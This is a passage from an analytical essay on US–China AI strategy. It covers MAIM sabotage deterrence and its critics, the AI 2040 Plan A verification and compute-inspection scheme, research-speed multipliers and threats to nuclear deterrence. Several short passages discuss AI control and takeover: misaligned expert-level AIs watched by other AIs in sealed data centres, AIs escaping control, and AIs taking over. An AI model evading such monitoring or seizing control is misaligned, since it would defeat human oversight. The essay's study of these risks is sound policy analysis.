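Another invented example illustrates the second reason. Two states dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. Today each has a 50 per cent chance of winning, so each can expect 40 from a war (half of 100, minus 10). Any split that gives each side more than 40 is better for both than fighting.

Now suppose that AI will soon raise one state's chance of winning to 90 per cent. War will then be worth 80 to that state, so it will never accept less than 80, leaving the other at most 20. The declining state can get 40 by fighting now, so it attacks. The rising state would gladly prevent the attack by promising to settle for 55 later, but nothing will make it keep the promise once it is stronger.

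Whether the other state has reason to attack depends on the size of the shift. If the rising state's chance of winning rose only from 50 to 60 per cent, war would be worth 50 to it, and the other state could still hope for as much as 50. The other state would get only 40 by fighting now, so it has no need to attack. In this example, peace holds as long as the shift is no larger than the two sides' combined losses from war, which are 20 per cent of the prize. A gradual shift also gives them time to adjust their bargain.

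Powell (2006) traced several kinds of war to the same mechanism, including wars that begin when states bargain over something that affects their future bargaining power. AI chips fit this description, because a government that gives up chips in one settlement will be weaker when it negotiates the next.

MAIM is one answer to the commitment problem. As long as a rival can still disable the rising state's project, it does not have to trust that state. MAIM stops working once the project is finished. Fearon himself doubts that the commitment problem will arise in this form. In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI is unlikely to free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. If so, *p* would be small and a preventive attack would be pointless.

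### The objections and the replies

MAIM requires each government to know roughly how close the other is to superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that this is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues admit. In a March 2025 commentary, RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr warned that the two sides would watch each other with near-paranoid intensity. Mazarr repeats their fear of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

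Inspections would help, but MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, finds the plan to obtain them circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to secure inspections, but without inspections a government may not know when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would endanger any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM at least proposes ways to improve it. They add that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and that security at most AI laboratories is lax. This is a fair answer to the suggestion that MAIM creates the visibility problem. But governments that have agreed to treat sabotage as a normal response are more likely to act on a false alarm.

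Hendrycks and colleagues would draw a red line at what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. MIRI objects that this is about the last point at which anyone could react, and that a developer might get from there to a decisive advantage before a rival could notice and respond. A developer could also approach the line in steps that each seemed too small to justify an attack. It could do so unintentionally, since a model that is better at programming in general will also be better at AI research.

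Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years, long enough to intervene. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't specified the threshold, and no rival has tested it. If warnings fail, a state can use early, limited sabotage to signal that a rival has gone too far.

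Vague threats can deter attacks on a power grid more easily than they can deter automated AI research. No country brings down another's grid in the ordinary course of business, but AI companies move towards automated research simply by improving their products. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the early stages of this automation may already be visible in the crucial role that AI coding agents now play in AI engineering. If so, developers are approaching the line in the way MIRI described.

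MIRI would therefore draw the line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of large numbers of them in data centres. Inspectors could check compliance with this line much more easily, but it would delay many of AI's benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that better inspections might let governments agree on earlier lines.

Critics also doubt that sabotage would do enough damage. Developers who discover that someone has corrupted a training run can go back to an earlier copy of the model. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises that Abecassis took part in, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides down without stopping either. Mowshowitz expects human saboteurs to become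 less effective as AI systems take over more of the work and the checking, and he questions what a few months' delay would achieve. If half of all successful attacks only postponed the danger, *q* in the starting case would in effect fall from 0.6 to 0.3, and the attack would no longer be worth carrying out.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr add that a state loses about as much by halting its project as by having it destroyed, because it ends up without the project in both cases. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that superintelligence is worth 100, the project costs 10 and sabotage has a 60 per cent chance of stopping it. Trying is then worth 30 on average (40 per cent of 100, minus 10), while giving up is worth nothing. A threat aimed only at the project will not deter this state. Deterring it would also require a threat of broader punishment, which MIRI warns is far more likely to escalate.

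Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. Repeated sabotage would slow a determined rival, make it spend money on protection and push it towards less risky methods. If it pressed on, everyone else would know its intentions. They doubt that any state would continue whatever the consequences. This is a sensible defence of sabotage as a way to gain time, but it is a good deal weaker than the original paper's claim that a state had to assume its rivals would disable its project before completion.

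Limited attacks are weak, which creates a danger of escalation. According to Mazarr, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI was evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion. Retaliation in kind might not deter such a government either, since a state that is losing the AI race would happily sacrifice its own AI industry to destroy the leader's.

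Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race itself creates the danger. They argue that states with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might start a war if they had no hope of stealing or disrupting their rivals' models, and that a known escalation ladder gives these states less drastic options to try first. They also reject the RAND researchers' description of the threat as coercive, because they see the state that bids for total dominance as the aggressor and its rivals as defending themselves. But a bid for dominance and an effort to cure diseases may use the same data centre. A government whose companies believed they were doing ordinary research would regard the sabotage as an unprovoked attack.

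The last objection is that the comparison with nuclear weapons is misleading. Wildeford and Delaney argued this in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* (April 2025). Hendrycks and Khoja summarise part of their argument as a doubt that states could retaliate reliably or identify an attacker. A model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why retaliation matters. In the model, a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy with probability *π* and wins a prize worth *V*. If it fails, retaliation does damage *D*. The attacker suffers a further loss *I* either way. The strike is worthwhile only if *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*.

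With invented values of *D* = 1,000 and *I* = 10, the prize must be worth more than 1,020 to justify a strike with an even chance of success, and more than 9,100 if the chance is 10 per cent. Secure retaliation therefore makes a first strike irrational for almost any prize. The model's version of an AGI race has no equivalent deterrent, because the winner dominates the loser so completely that the loser cannot hit back.

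Hendrycks and Khoja say they meant the nuclear parallel as a teaching aid. MAIM works by preventing a project from being completed, so it needs neither retaliation nor proof of who was responsible. They compare MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They hope it will last only some years, until states can build something easier to verify.

The reply addresses retaliation and attribution, but it gives up much of the reassurance that the nuclear comparison offered. China, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons with which to answer an attack. Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, which rested on neither side being able to strike first successfully, whereas MAIM depends on both being ready to do so. A country that launched its missiles quickly would still suffer retaliation, but one that built superintelligence quickly and secretly might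 escape punishment. MAIM therefore rewards the secret sprint it is supposed to prevent, unless inspections are good enough to catch it.

### Vulnerability or resilience

Delaney estimated the probability of the prediction in three steps. He gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gave a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. If both held, he gave a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplied together, these come to about 25 per cent, which is high enough that a government should take the prediction seriously, though not rely on it. The figure is rough, partly because, as he notes, China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back hard.

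In 2026, several RAND researchers proposed the opposite approach, in which countries make their AI projects hard to attack. In Mazarr's version, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence, keep up in AI development, and hide, disperse and harden its facilities. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends resilience over trying to win or restrict the race. These proposals lower *q* until an attack is no longer worthwhile, while MAIM keeps *q* high to deter a bid for dominance.

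The choice between them depends largely on how superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects many small steps, with progress much faster in some fields than in others, so that neither country ever faces a single moment of defeat. If he is right, threats of sabotage would add danger while preventing little. But if automated research can produce a sudden leap, having two well-protected projects would leave each government unable to stop the other's, even if it believed that an AI there was about to escape control.

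Fear of shared dangers, such as misalignment, might also lead the United States and China to cooperate. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds such dangers to a game model of the race and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. Hendrycks and colleagues mention one possible form of cooperation, a joint off-switch that would let governments halt dangerous projects together instead of attacking them.

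## A verified deal in AI 2040: Plan A

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China first agree to inspections. Each then puts its data centres where the other can destroy them, so that neither dares to cheat. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, hoped that the threat of sabotage would push governments into accepting inspections.

The AI Futures Project calls its method "scenario scrutiny", which Lawfare explains as testing a policy by spelling out in detail how it might work. The US is the only country that the scenario assumes will act wisely. Other countries try to thwart it when doing so serves their interests, so the scenario can show how a rival might break the agreement.

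### Ten more years

AI dominates the American presidential election of 2028. The government can see an intelligence explosion coming, but its analysts insist that China will gain a dangerous advantage if the United States slows down alone. In 2029 the new president proposes that the two countries regulate AI together, and China agrees. Both stop all large-scale AI research for about six months.

In the early 2030s, the US and China let development resume under a shared limit on AI capabilities, which they raise together. Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba still train and sell models that people everywhere can use, but they must work in data centres that both governments monitor. Other countries accept the rules in return for data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth from AI.

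The two governments stop raising the capability ceiling in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts. The AI Futures Project thinks people could safely use even misaligned systems at that level. The systems would run in sealed data centres, where AIs from other companies and countries would watch them and report anything suspicious to human monitors. These measures would not contain a superintelligence, so the governments use the expert-level systems to work out how to align their successors.

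Even with the ceiling in place, the world economy grows by about 85 per cent a year in 2032–33, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. Growth this fast could restart the race. Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of an American economy growing by 150 per cent a year and a Chinese one by 100 per cent. If they started level, the American economy would be about nine times the size of the Chinese one after ten years. In the story, the governments confine this kind of growth to special economic zones that all of them can inspect.

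Around 2040 the governments are satisfied that their AIs are aligned and give the AIs the final say over decisions such as launching nuclear weapons, while human leaders keep control of ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows that year instead of in 2030. In both endings of *AI 2027*, AIs also end up enforcing the peace, but at least one government does not know its AI's goals. *Plan A* gives researchers about ten years to work out what those goals are, although the handover would still be a disaster if they were wrong. Alexander adds that the date was chosen partly for storytelling convenience, and that if the AIs asked for until 2100 to be sure, people should agree.

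### Counting the chips

The agreement has to work even if each government expects the other to cheat. Inspectors need to know where the chips are and what they are running. They would start with chips because, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains, advanced AI requires them, and large data centres are much easier to monitor than data or algorithms.

New chips are easier to account for than existing ones. The few companies that design advanced AI chips and the few factories that make them are all in the United States, China or countries that depend on one of the two. The governments order the factories to supply only licensed customers, and inspectors from both sides check the deliveries. Most existing chips are in data centres that are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a power station produces. Inspectors use the manufacturers' sales records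 to look for the rest. Based on these methods, the AI Futures Project estimates that 98.5 per cent of China's chips are accounted for. It assumes that China hides the other 1.5 per cent and uses them to build the most dangerous military AI it can.

The team measures compute in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million of these at the start of 2029, and about half are used for AI research. If China still owns 8 per cent of the total, as it does before the deal, the 1.5 per cent of its stock that the team expects the search to miss is about 240,000. The branch of the story in which China cheats assumes the search misses about 500,000, roughly twice as many.

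A hidden project with 500,000 chips has one two-hundredth of the compute that open research had in 2029. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times more compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the same rule works in reverse, the hidden project would need about 40 years to do one year's work. The team's own estimate is more cautious, at a little over a decade, partly because the hidden project would learn many of the algorithms that others discover.

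By the same rule, if China hid five million chips instead of 500,000, its project would run five times faster and do a decade's work in two years. But five million would be nearly a third of all its chips, and inspectors with access to the factories' records would be unlikely to overlook that many. A hidden project would also struggle to replace chips that wore out. On these numbers, a deal could survive substantial cheating over chips.

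### Checking what the chips do

*Plan A* divides data centres into research sites, which train new models, and inference sites, which run finished ones for users. A government could cheat by secretly training a model at an inference site.

Training spreads a model over many racks (cabinets of chips), which must keep exchanging large amounts of data. Answering users' questions requires much less. The AI Futures Project would therefore remove the fast network that connects the racks. Inspectors could also cap traffic on the ordinary network. At 10 megabytes a second, a rack would need more than a day to send one full update to a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

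Inspectors would also record the data going in and out of each rack, then rerun random samples on separate machines to check that an approved model had produced the recorded answers. Even if they tested only one computation in every thousand, a cheat who ran 3,000 forbidden ones would have about a 5 per cent chance of escaping detection.

Some of this equipment does not exist yet. The plan calls for wiping the racks' memory periodically so that the results of secret training cannot build up, but in an early test engineers took about 24 hours to prove they had wiped one rack, and they still missed more than 100 terabytes. Keeping the storage drives outside the racks might cut the time to under an hour. Researchers are also developing training methods that need much less communication, which would make a cap on traffic less effective.

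Alexander puts the remaining development work at one to two years. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, similarly finds that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The cost would be small compared with what these countries spend on AI. The interview summary puts the first equipment at less than ten billion dollars and says later equipment would add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre.

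### When the ideas leak

Algorithms are harder to control because researchers can memorise them. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, one of the scenario's supplements, compares four ways of handling algorithms and gives rough guesses at how much algorithmic progress would reach hidden projects.

| Arrangement | Who can see the research | Share that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone | About 67% |
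| Filtered transparency | Researchers and inspectors at a secure site, who publish edited reports | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and inspectors who may not leave the site or send information out | About 14% |
| A ban on large-scale AI research | Nobody, because there is no such research | Not applicable |

The AI Futures Project chooses publishing research, even though this option leaks the most, because it considers bad regulation more dangerous than hidden projects. If research stayed secret, officials would have to rely on company employees, who have an interest in the answer, to tell them whether a model was safe. Publication would also weaken the race between companies, since a company would gain little from a discovery that its competitors could use at once.

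Only the weights, some of the training data and a few other details stay secret. Everything that leaves a research site passes through a channel limited to about one megabyte a second, and a copy goes into a public database. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal a three-terabyte file within two hours. Sending that file through this channel would take about five weeks at full capacity, or more than nine years if a thief had to hide it in 1 per cent of the traffic.

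Since the algorithms will leak, governments under the plan try to limit new ones by restricting research on them. They let AI improve mainly through larger numbers of chips, which a hidden project cannot get.

If algorithms improved faster than this, the hidden project would benefit too. A discovery that made every chip 200 times more effective would give China's 500,000 hidden chips as much power as all the world's AI research had in 2029, and the estimate of more than a decade would no longer hold. Alexander accepts that an agreement that doesn't rely on trust becomes impossible once someone can train a dangerous AI on an ordinary university's equipment, which is one reason he wants to finish within a few decades.

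In the discussion under the announcement of *AI 2040*, one reader argued that scientists would probably find such an algorithm, so governments should stop them from publishing. The reader proposed that only researchers with security clearance see advanced work, and that Chinese and American officials be permanently present in each other's laboratories. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then know the algorithm and could run it secretly, so secrecy might keep it from criminals but would not protect the two governments from each other. The AI Futures Project added that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe, but said it was open to stricter rules if they had political support.

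Another reader doubted that officials could slow algorithmic progress much. He imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a method that makes its AI more pleasant to use. Academics notice that the model also seems smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff and is busy with complaints about political bias and a data centre that is harming fish. By the time it acts, companies in Europe and America have copied the method, nothing terrible has happened, and no president wants a diplomatic crisis over a small change in a safety score. He thought such a system would at best halve the pace of progress.

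This is a serious problem for *Plan A*, because the estimate of how long a hidden project would take depends on algorithms improving slowly. Romeo Dean, one of the scenario's writers, has accepted that publication would not be enough to slow that improvement and that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulators.

### Data centres in Mongolia

*Plan A* puts nearly all American data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese forces, and nearly all Chinese ones in Canada. American chips stop working unless they regularly receive encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips need the same from the United States. A government that detects cheating stops sending the messages and destroys the other's data centres. The AI Futures Project calls this Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. The idea closely resembles MAIM, and after one of MAIM's inventors complained about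 the missing credit, the team apologised and promised a footnote.

The threat has to be severe because the plan allows so much compute to accumulate. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by the research group Forethought, calculates that the world's AI compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If speed increases fivefold for every tenfold increase in compute, an intelligence explosion would be 25 times faster in 2033 and about 600 times faster in 2040. One that would otherwise last a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Published algorithms that regulators had banned would add to the danger, since a cheat could start using all of them at once.

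Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat, because doing so could make its own position worse. Suppose the United States cheats in 2040, when it has 35 per cent of the world's compute and China has 20. Both countries also keep chips in storage, out of each other's reach, in the old proportions of 80 per cent for the United States and 8 for China. If China destroys the American data centres, the United States destroys the Chinese ones, and both are left with only their stored chips. China would go from having a little over half as much compute as the United States to a tenth as much.

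Fear of retaliation, which stops each side from attacking in nuclear deterrence, could here stop a government from enforcing the agreement. To prevent the cheat from rebuilding quickly, its rival would have to destroy its chip factories and robots as well as its data centres, and by then factories and robots make up most of the physical economy. A government would do this only if it was convinced that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion would be worse, and it would have to stay convinced through several changes of leadership. The threat is more believable coming from the United States, which would come out of the destruction with a larger lead over China than before.

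Exposed data centres also create a danger of false alarms. If inspectors had a 1 per cent chance each year of wrongly reporting a serious violation, the chance of at least one such report in a decade would be about 10 per cent. A government with only hours to respond could not investigate properly. Forethought suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres without human approval, which would make the threat more credible but a false alarm much more dangerous.

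The "continue" messages partly solve this problem. A government that suspected cheating could stop sending them, which would shut down the other side's chips without damaging anything, and resume if it turned out to be wrong. If a data centre kept running after the messages stopped, that would be good evidence that someone had tampered with the chips, and the government could wait for that evidence before bombing. But this works only if the government can observe the site at every moment, and the cheating side might have forces ready to defend the data centre as soon as the messages stopped.

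Forethought leans towards freezing the number of chips at first and letting algorithms improve slowly, though it is unsure whether this is safer than adding chips. Its reason is that governments could add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy chips they had already built. The AI Futures Project prefers to add chips because very large models can be powerful while still reasoning in text that people can read, and more efficient models might not reason this way. Slow progress in algorithms would also help hidden projects more than adding chips would.

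### Who would sign it

This equipment doesn't give governments a reason to want a deal. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, diplomats have a workable inspection scheme, but both governments refuse it. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of something like *Plan A* happening at only 5 to 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo thinks there would be about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if it did.

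Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, collected the main objections, starting with the claims that America would never do it and that China wouldn't either. He replied to both that anyone who believes this should start looking for an alternative. He also quoted a critic who could not imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres on the grounds that Canada was a soft target for the United States, but Mowshowitz thought the money would persuade them.

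Alexander's reply to the first two objections is a reasonable defence of publishing the plan, but it does not make the plan more likely. His better answer, borrowed from the economist Milton Friedman, is that political change comes in crises and favours whoever has a plan ready. This applies to verification because a frightened government can sign an agreement in weeks but cannot develop monitoring equipment that quickly.

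A reader of *AI 2040* thought a crisis might instead lead the US government to take over the AI companies. The public already dislikes these companies, American law gives the President wide powers over industry, and competing candidates would find it simpler to promise a takeover than a treaty with Beijing. The scenario does not explore this. A takeover would not rule out a treaty, and might make one easier to enforce, but it would abandon the competition between private companies that *Plan A* relies on to keep power from becoming too concentrated.

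Another reader noted that the deal would make ordinary Chinese people rich while reducing the power of the leaders who had to sign it. The team answered that those leaders would be in much more danger if the United States reached superintelligence first.

Governments that did sign would still have to agree on where to set the ceiling. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan details how each side can monitor the other but gives no procedure for making joint decisions. Suppose American scientists consider a new model too dangerous and Chinese scientists disagree. Inspectors can confirm that neither country has trained it yet, but they cannot settle whether either should. Under the plan, open research and trustworthy AI advisers are meant to bring the two sides' views closer.

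To people who do not expect superintelligence, the plan has large drawbacks and no purpose. The AI Futures Project accepts this in *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, saying that nearly all of its disagreement with Krier, a critic of the plan, stems from differing views on whether superintelligence is a real prospect.

### The other plans

*AI 2040: Plan A* also contains shorter scenarios in which the United States chooses differently. In Plan D it simply races. In Plan C the leading developers use up their lead on safety work, as OpenBrain does in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. This gives them far less time than an agreement would.

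In Plan B the United States sabotages Chinese AI to gain time. In *AI 2040 Plan B Fight China*, an audio version of this branch, cyberattacks on data centres and chip factories escalate to physical strikes. Even so, by 2031 China is on course to reach superintelligence within the year, and the President must either let American AIs take over or go to war. The AI Futures Project would advise the President to refuse both and look for a better option. It ranks even a well-executed Plan B below *Plan A* and Plan S, because sabotage is easy to get wrong and the time it gains may end in war.

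The AI Futures Project says Plan S, a long shutdown of AI development, might be better than *Plan A*. Its main worry is that the shutdown agreement would eventually collapse and the race would resume with little gained from the delay. The history of arms control offers some support for this worry. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for about three decades, until Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years before the United States left it. According to a passage quoted by the blogger hardlyworking1 in *Executive summary*, the choice between the two plans may depend on how long one expects a US–China deal to last and how hard one expects alignment to be.

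One reader suggested making a collapse less dangerous by destroying the chip factories, the machines that equip them and many existing chips. Rebuilding them would take 10 to 20 years, during which governments could negotiate again. The AI Futures Project agreed that this might be as good as its own plan, but said that a hidden project with 100,000 chips might gain a decisive advantage in a world that had given up AI, while it would matter little in a world full of monitored AI. The reader answered that the hidden project would still have to build robots and weapons factories, which everyone would notice. This is a good answer unless the hidden AI could do great harm without them, for example through hacking or biology.

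Nate Soares of MIRI prefers Plan S for a different reason. He expects people who work on alignment with AI help to reach wrong answers and to continue when they should stop. If he is right, ten years of research by expert-level AIs would mostly produce false confidence. He praised *Plan A* as the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, but thought its main chance of success was to turn up evidence alarming enough to make leaders switch to a shutdown.

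MIRI published its own draft agreement in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and halt progress towards superintelligence, with no set end date, until someone could build it safely. Existing AI applications would stay in use. MIRI acknowledges that the world would lose some of the benefits of better AI, that the United States would give up its lead, and that inspections might expose sensitive information. The agreement would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This ban addresses the problem of leaking algorithms more directly than *Plan A* does, but governments would have to monitor scientists' research, which is much harder to detect than a data centre.

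## Does a lead of a few months decide everything?

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China accept foreign inspectors and exposed data centres so that neither can get a few months ahead. Aschenbrenner's national project and the sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy* also make sense only if a short lead in AI is worth far more than a short lead in most other technologies. The case for that view is that AI will speed up AI research until a few months yield years of progress, and that the leader can turn this progress into military dominance before its rival responds. A government that doubted either claim would have much less reason to risk a war or rely on an AI it did not trust.

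### Two months at different speeds

The value of a two-month lead depends on the research multiplier. Overall progress is slower than progress in algorithms because the supply of chips grows at its usual rate.

| Multiplier | Algorithmic progress in two months | Overall progress in two months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 months | 3 months |
| 10 | 20 months | 11 months |
| 25 | 50 months | 26 months |
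| 50 | 100 months | 51 months |

The bottom row overstates the problem facing the committee in *AI 2027*, because it uses a multiplier of 50 for the whole two months. In the story the multiplier is 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September. A rough interpolation puts the work separating OpenBrain from DeepCent in September at about four years of ordinary research on algorithms, half of what the simple calculation suggests. But the gap is widening. In August OpenBrain makes 25 months of progress, while DeepCent, whose multiplier is only 10, makes 10 months.

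Diminishing returns could close the gap again. If OpenBrain reached the limits of its research and stopped improving, DeepCent would reach the same limits some months later, and the lead would disappear unless OpenBrain had already used it. *AI 2027* expects Agent-4 to approach the limits of its own design quickly, and progress continues only because Agent-4 designs a successor that works very differently. Delaney adds that no single threshold decides the outcome. If China's AI always remains nearly as good as America's, arriving a week later will not ruin China.

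### Where the multipliers come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, set out four milestones on the way to superintelligence. They estimate how long humans would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI help or more chips, then how much AI would speed them up.

| Milestone | Multiplier | Human research needed to reach the next milestone | Calendar time with AI |
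|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches the best coders, but is faster and cheaper | 5 | 4 years | About 4 months |
| AI matches the best AI researchers, but is faster and cheaper | 25 | 19 years | About 4 months |
| AI far exceeds the best AI researchers | 250 | 95 years | About 2 months |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | | |

Each step needs about five times as much research as the one before, but the multiplier on research speed rises at least as fast, so later steps do not take longer. If the multiplier stayed at 25, the 19 years of human research would take nine months and the 95 years would take nearly four years. These figures are medians with very wide ranges. For the last step, Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80 per cent interval runs from 2.4 to a million years of human research.

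Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate of 25 depends heavily on how much a shortage of chips would slow research. They imagine researchers who work 30 times faster but have no more chips, so each has a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of their own working time. In an informal poll, the median estimate from six AI safety researchers was that they would work at 60 per cent of their usual pace with a tenth of the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lower this to 40 per cent for researchers at leading companies, whose work needs more chips, and extrapolate to 22 per cent for a thirtieth of the compute. Thirty times 22 per cent is about 7. They then multiply by 3 because there would be many more researchers, by 2.5 because every copy would be as good as the best human, and by roughly a half because copies share the same blind spots, which gives 26. Another method gave 417, which they set aside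 because it felt too high.

If having a tenth of the compute slowed researchers to 20 per cent of their usual pace instead of 40 per cent, a similar extrapolation would give about 3 instead of 7, and a final multiplier of about 10. If it slowed them to 10 per cent, working faster would gain them nothing, because they would spend all the extra time waiting for experiments to finish.

Some sceptics think the supply of chips tightly limits AI research. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes the slow takeoff they expect, in which AI gets a little smarter, automates a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and uses the new chips to improve again, over decades. *AI 2027* answers that better algorithms get more out of existing chips. The sceptics reply that researchers need chips to find out which algorithms work. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI engineers to stretch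 the supply by catching bugs before an experiment starts, stopping it once the result is clear, and running smaller versions where possible. These savings are believable, but a laboratory that already works this way cannot gain from them again.

### What OpenAI has measured

OpenAI has published some of the best evidence on how far AI research has been automated. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the company's research agents were working 3.1 days for every day of human labour, up from less than one day before June. In September OpenAI said it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People still choose what to research, and more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

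OpenAI's November follow-up, *The jagged frontier*, estimated how often agents succeeded at research tasks that researchers gave them and that would take a person two to four hours. It put the share completed without help at 46 per cent in October, up from 23 per cent in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, stressed how uneven the results were. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

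Simple arithmetic relates the success rate to the multiplier, although they measure different things. If agents did 46 per cent of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go a little under twice as fast. For research to go 50 times as fast, agents would have to do 98 per cent of the work. On this evidence, the present multiplier is much nearer to 2 than to 50, and a two-month lead amounts to a few months of research. However, the success rate doubled in seven months, so the evidence does not show what the multiplier will be in two years.

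OpenAI's figures also suggest that a shortage of chips may limit its research more than a shortage of ideas. In August the company restricted work on its strongest model, Astra, to more secure facilities. Within a week, researchers were using enough chips for training runs and experiments on other models to offset about 85 per cent of the fall in Astra's use. If they had been short of ideas, more chips would probably have sat idle. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as agents remove other obstacles, and does not expect overall progress to keep pace with its measures of agent use.

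### From better models to weapons

A country cannot threaten anyone with an algorithm until it has used the algorithm to design a weapon, built and tested that weapon, and given it to people trained to use it. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, but the new drones, missiles and interceptors are not in place until 2029. The scenario compares the factory-building in between to the Second World War, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks.

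The scenario estimates that a robot economy cut off from the human one would double in about a year, which is very fast but much longer than the lead lasts. At that rate, a two-month head start would give a country about 12 per cent more factories than its rival. If factories doubled every month, it would have four times as many. A short lead therefore decides an industrial race only if factories can copy themselves within weeks, which the scenario considers possible eventually. In the story, DeepCent is three months behind, and both countries still end up heavily armed.

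The leading country might win with better designs instead of more factories, or with weapons that need no factories. American officials in the scenario worry about hacking, because a country could use a new cyberweapon as soon as it was ready. The value of a few months' lead depends mostly on what such fast methods could do to a rival with nuclear weapons.

### Submarines, launchers and bunkers

Nuclear deterrence rests on a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still devastate the attacker. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, asked in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 whether AI could eliminate this capability. In a later interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, they described three ways a country could take it away from a rival. It could destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the communications that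 carry the order to launch, or shoot down whatever the rival fired back.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that cost has kept countries from being able to find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces, and that AI could remove this obstacle by the mid-2030s. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, and certain laser sensors work to a depth of 200 metres in clear weather. With enough satellites, a country could search whole oceans, then send underwater drones to follow the submarines it found. The same satellites could track the trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would shoot down any missiles that survived the attack. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, so an attack might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, and leaders might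 be more willing to order it.

Pimpale's argument depends on the cost of attack relative to defence. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. Pimpale imagines that AI cuts the price of the interceptor to $100,000. That is a hundredfold reduction, but he forecasts only a tenfold one, which would make the interceptor cost as much as the missile. Even a tenfold reduction would be hard to achieve. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he examines, research and administration make up between half and 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall to between a third and a half of their present level. The rest of the reduction would have to come from cheaper parts and assembly. Pimpale gives reasons to expect some of this. For example, the sensors that satellites use to orient themselves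 can cost over $100,000, though their parts may be worth a few thousand.

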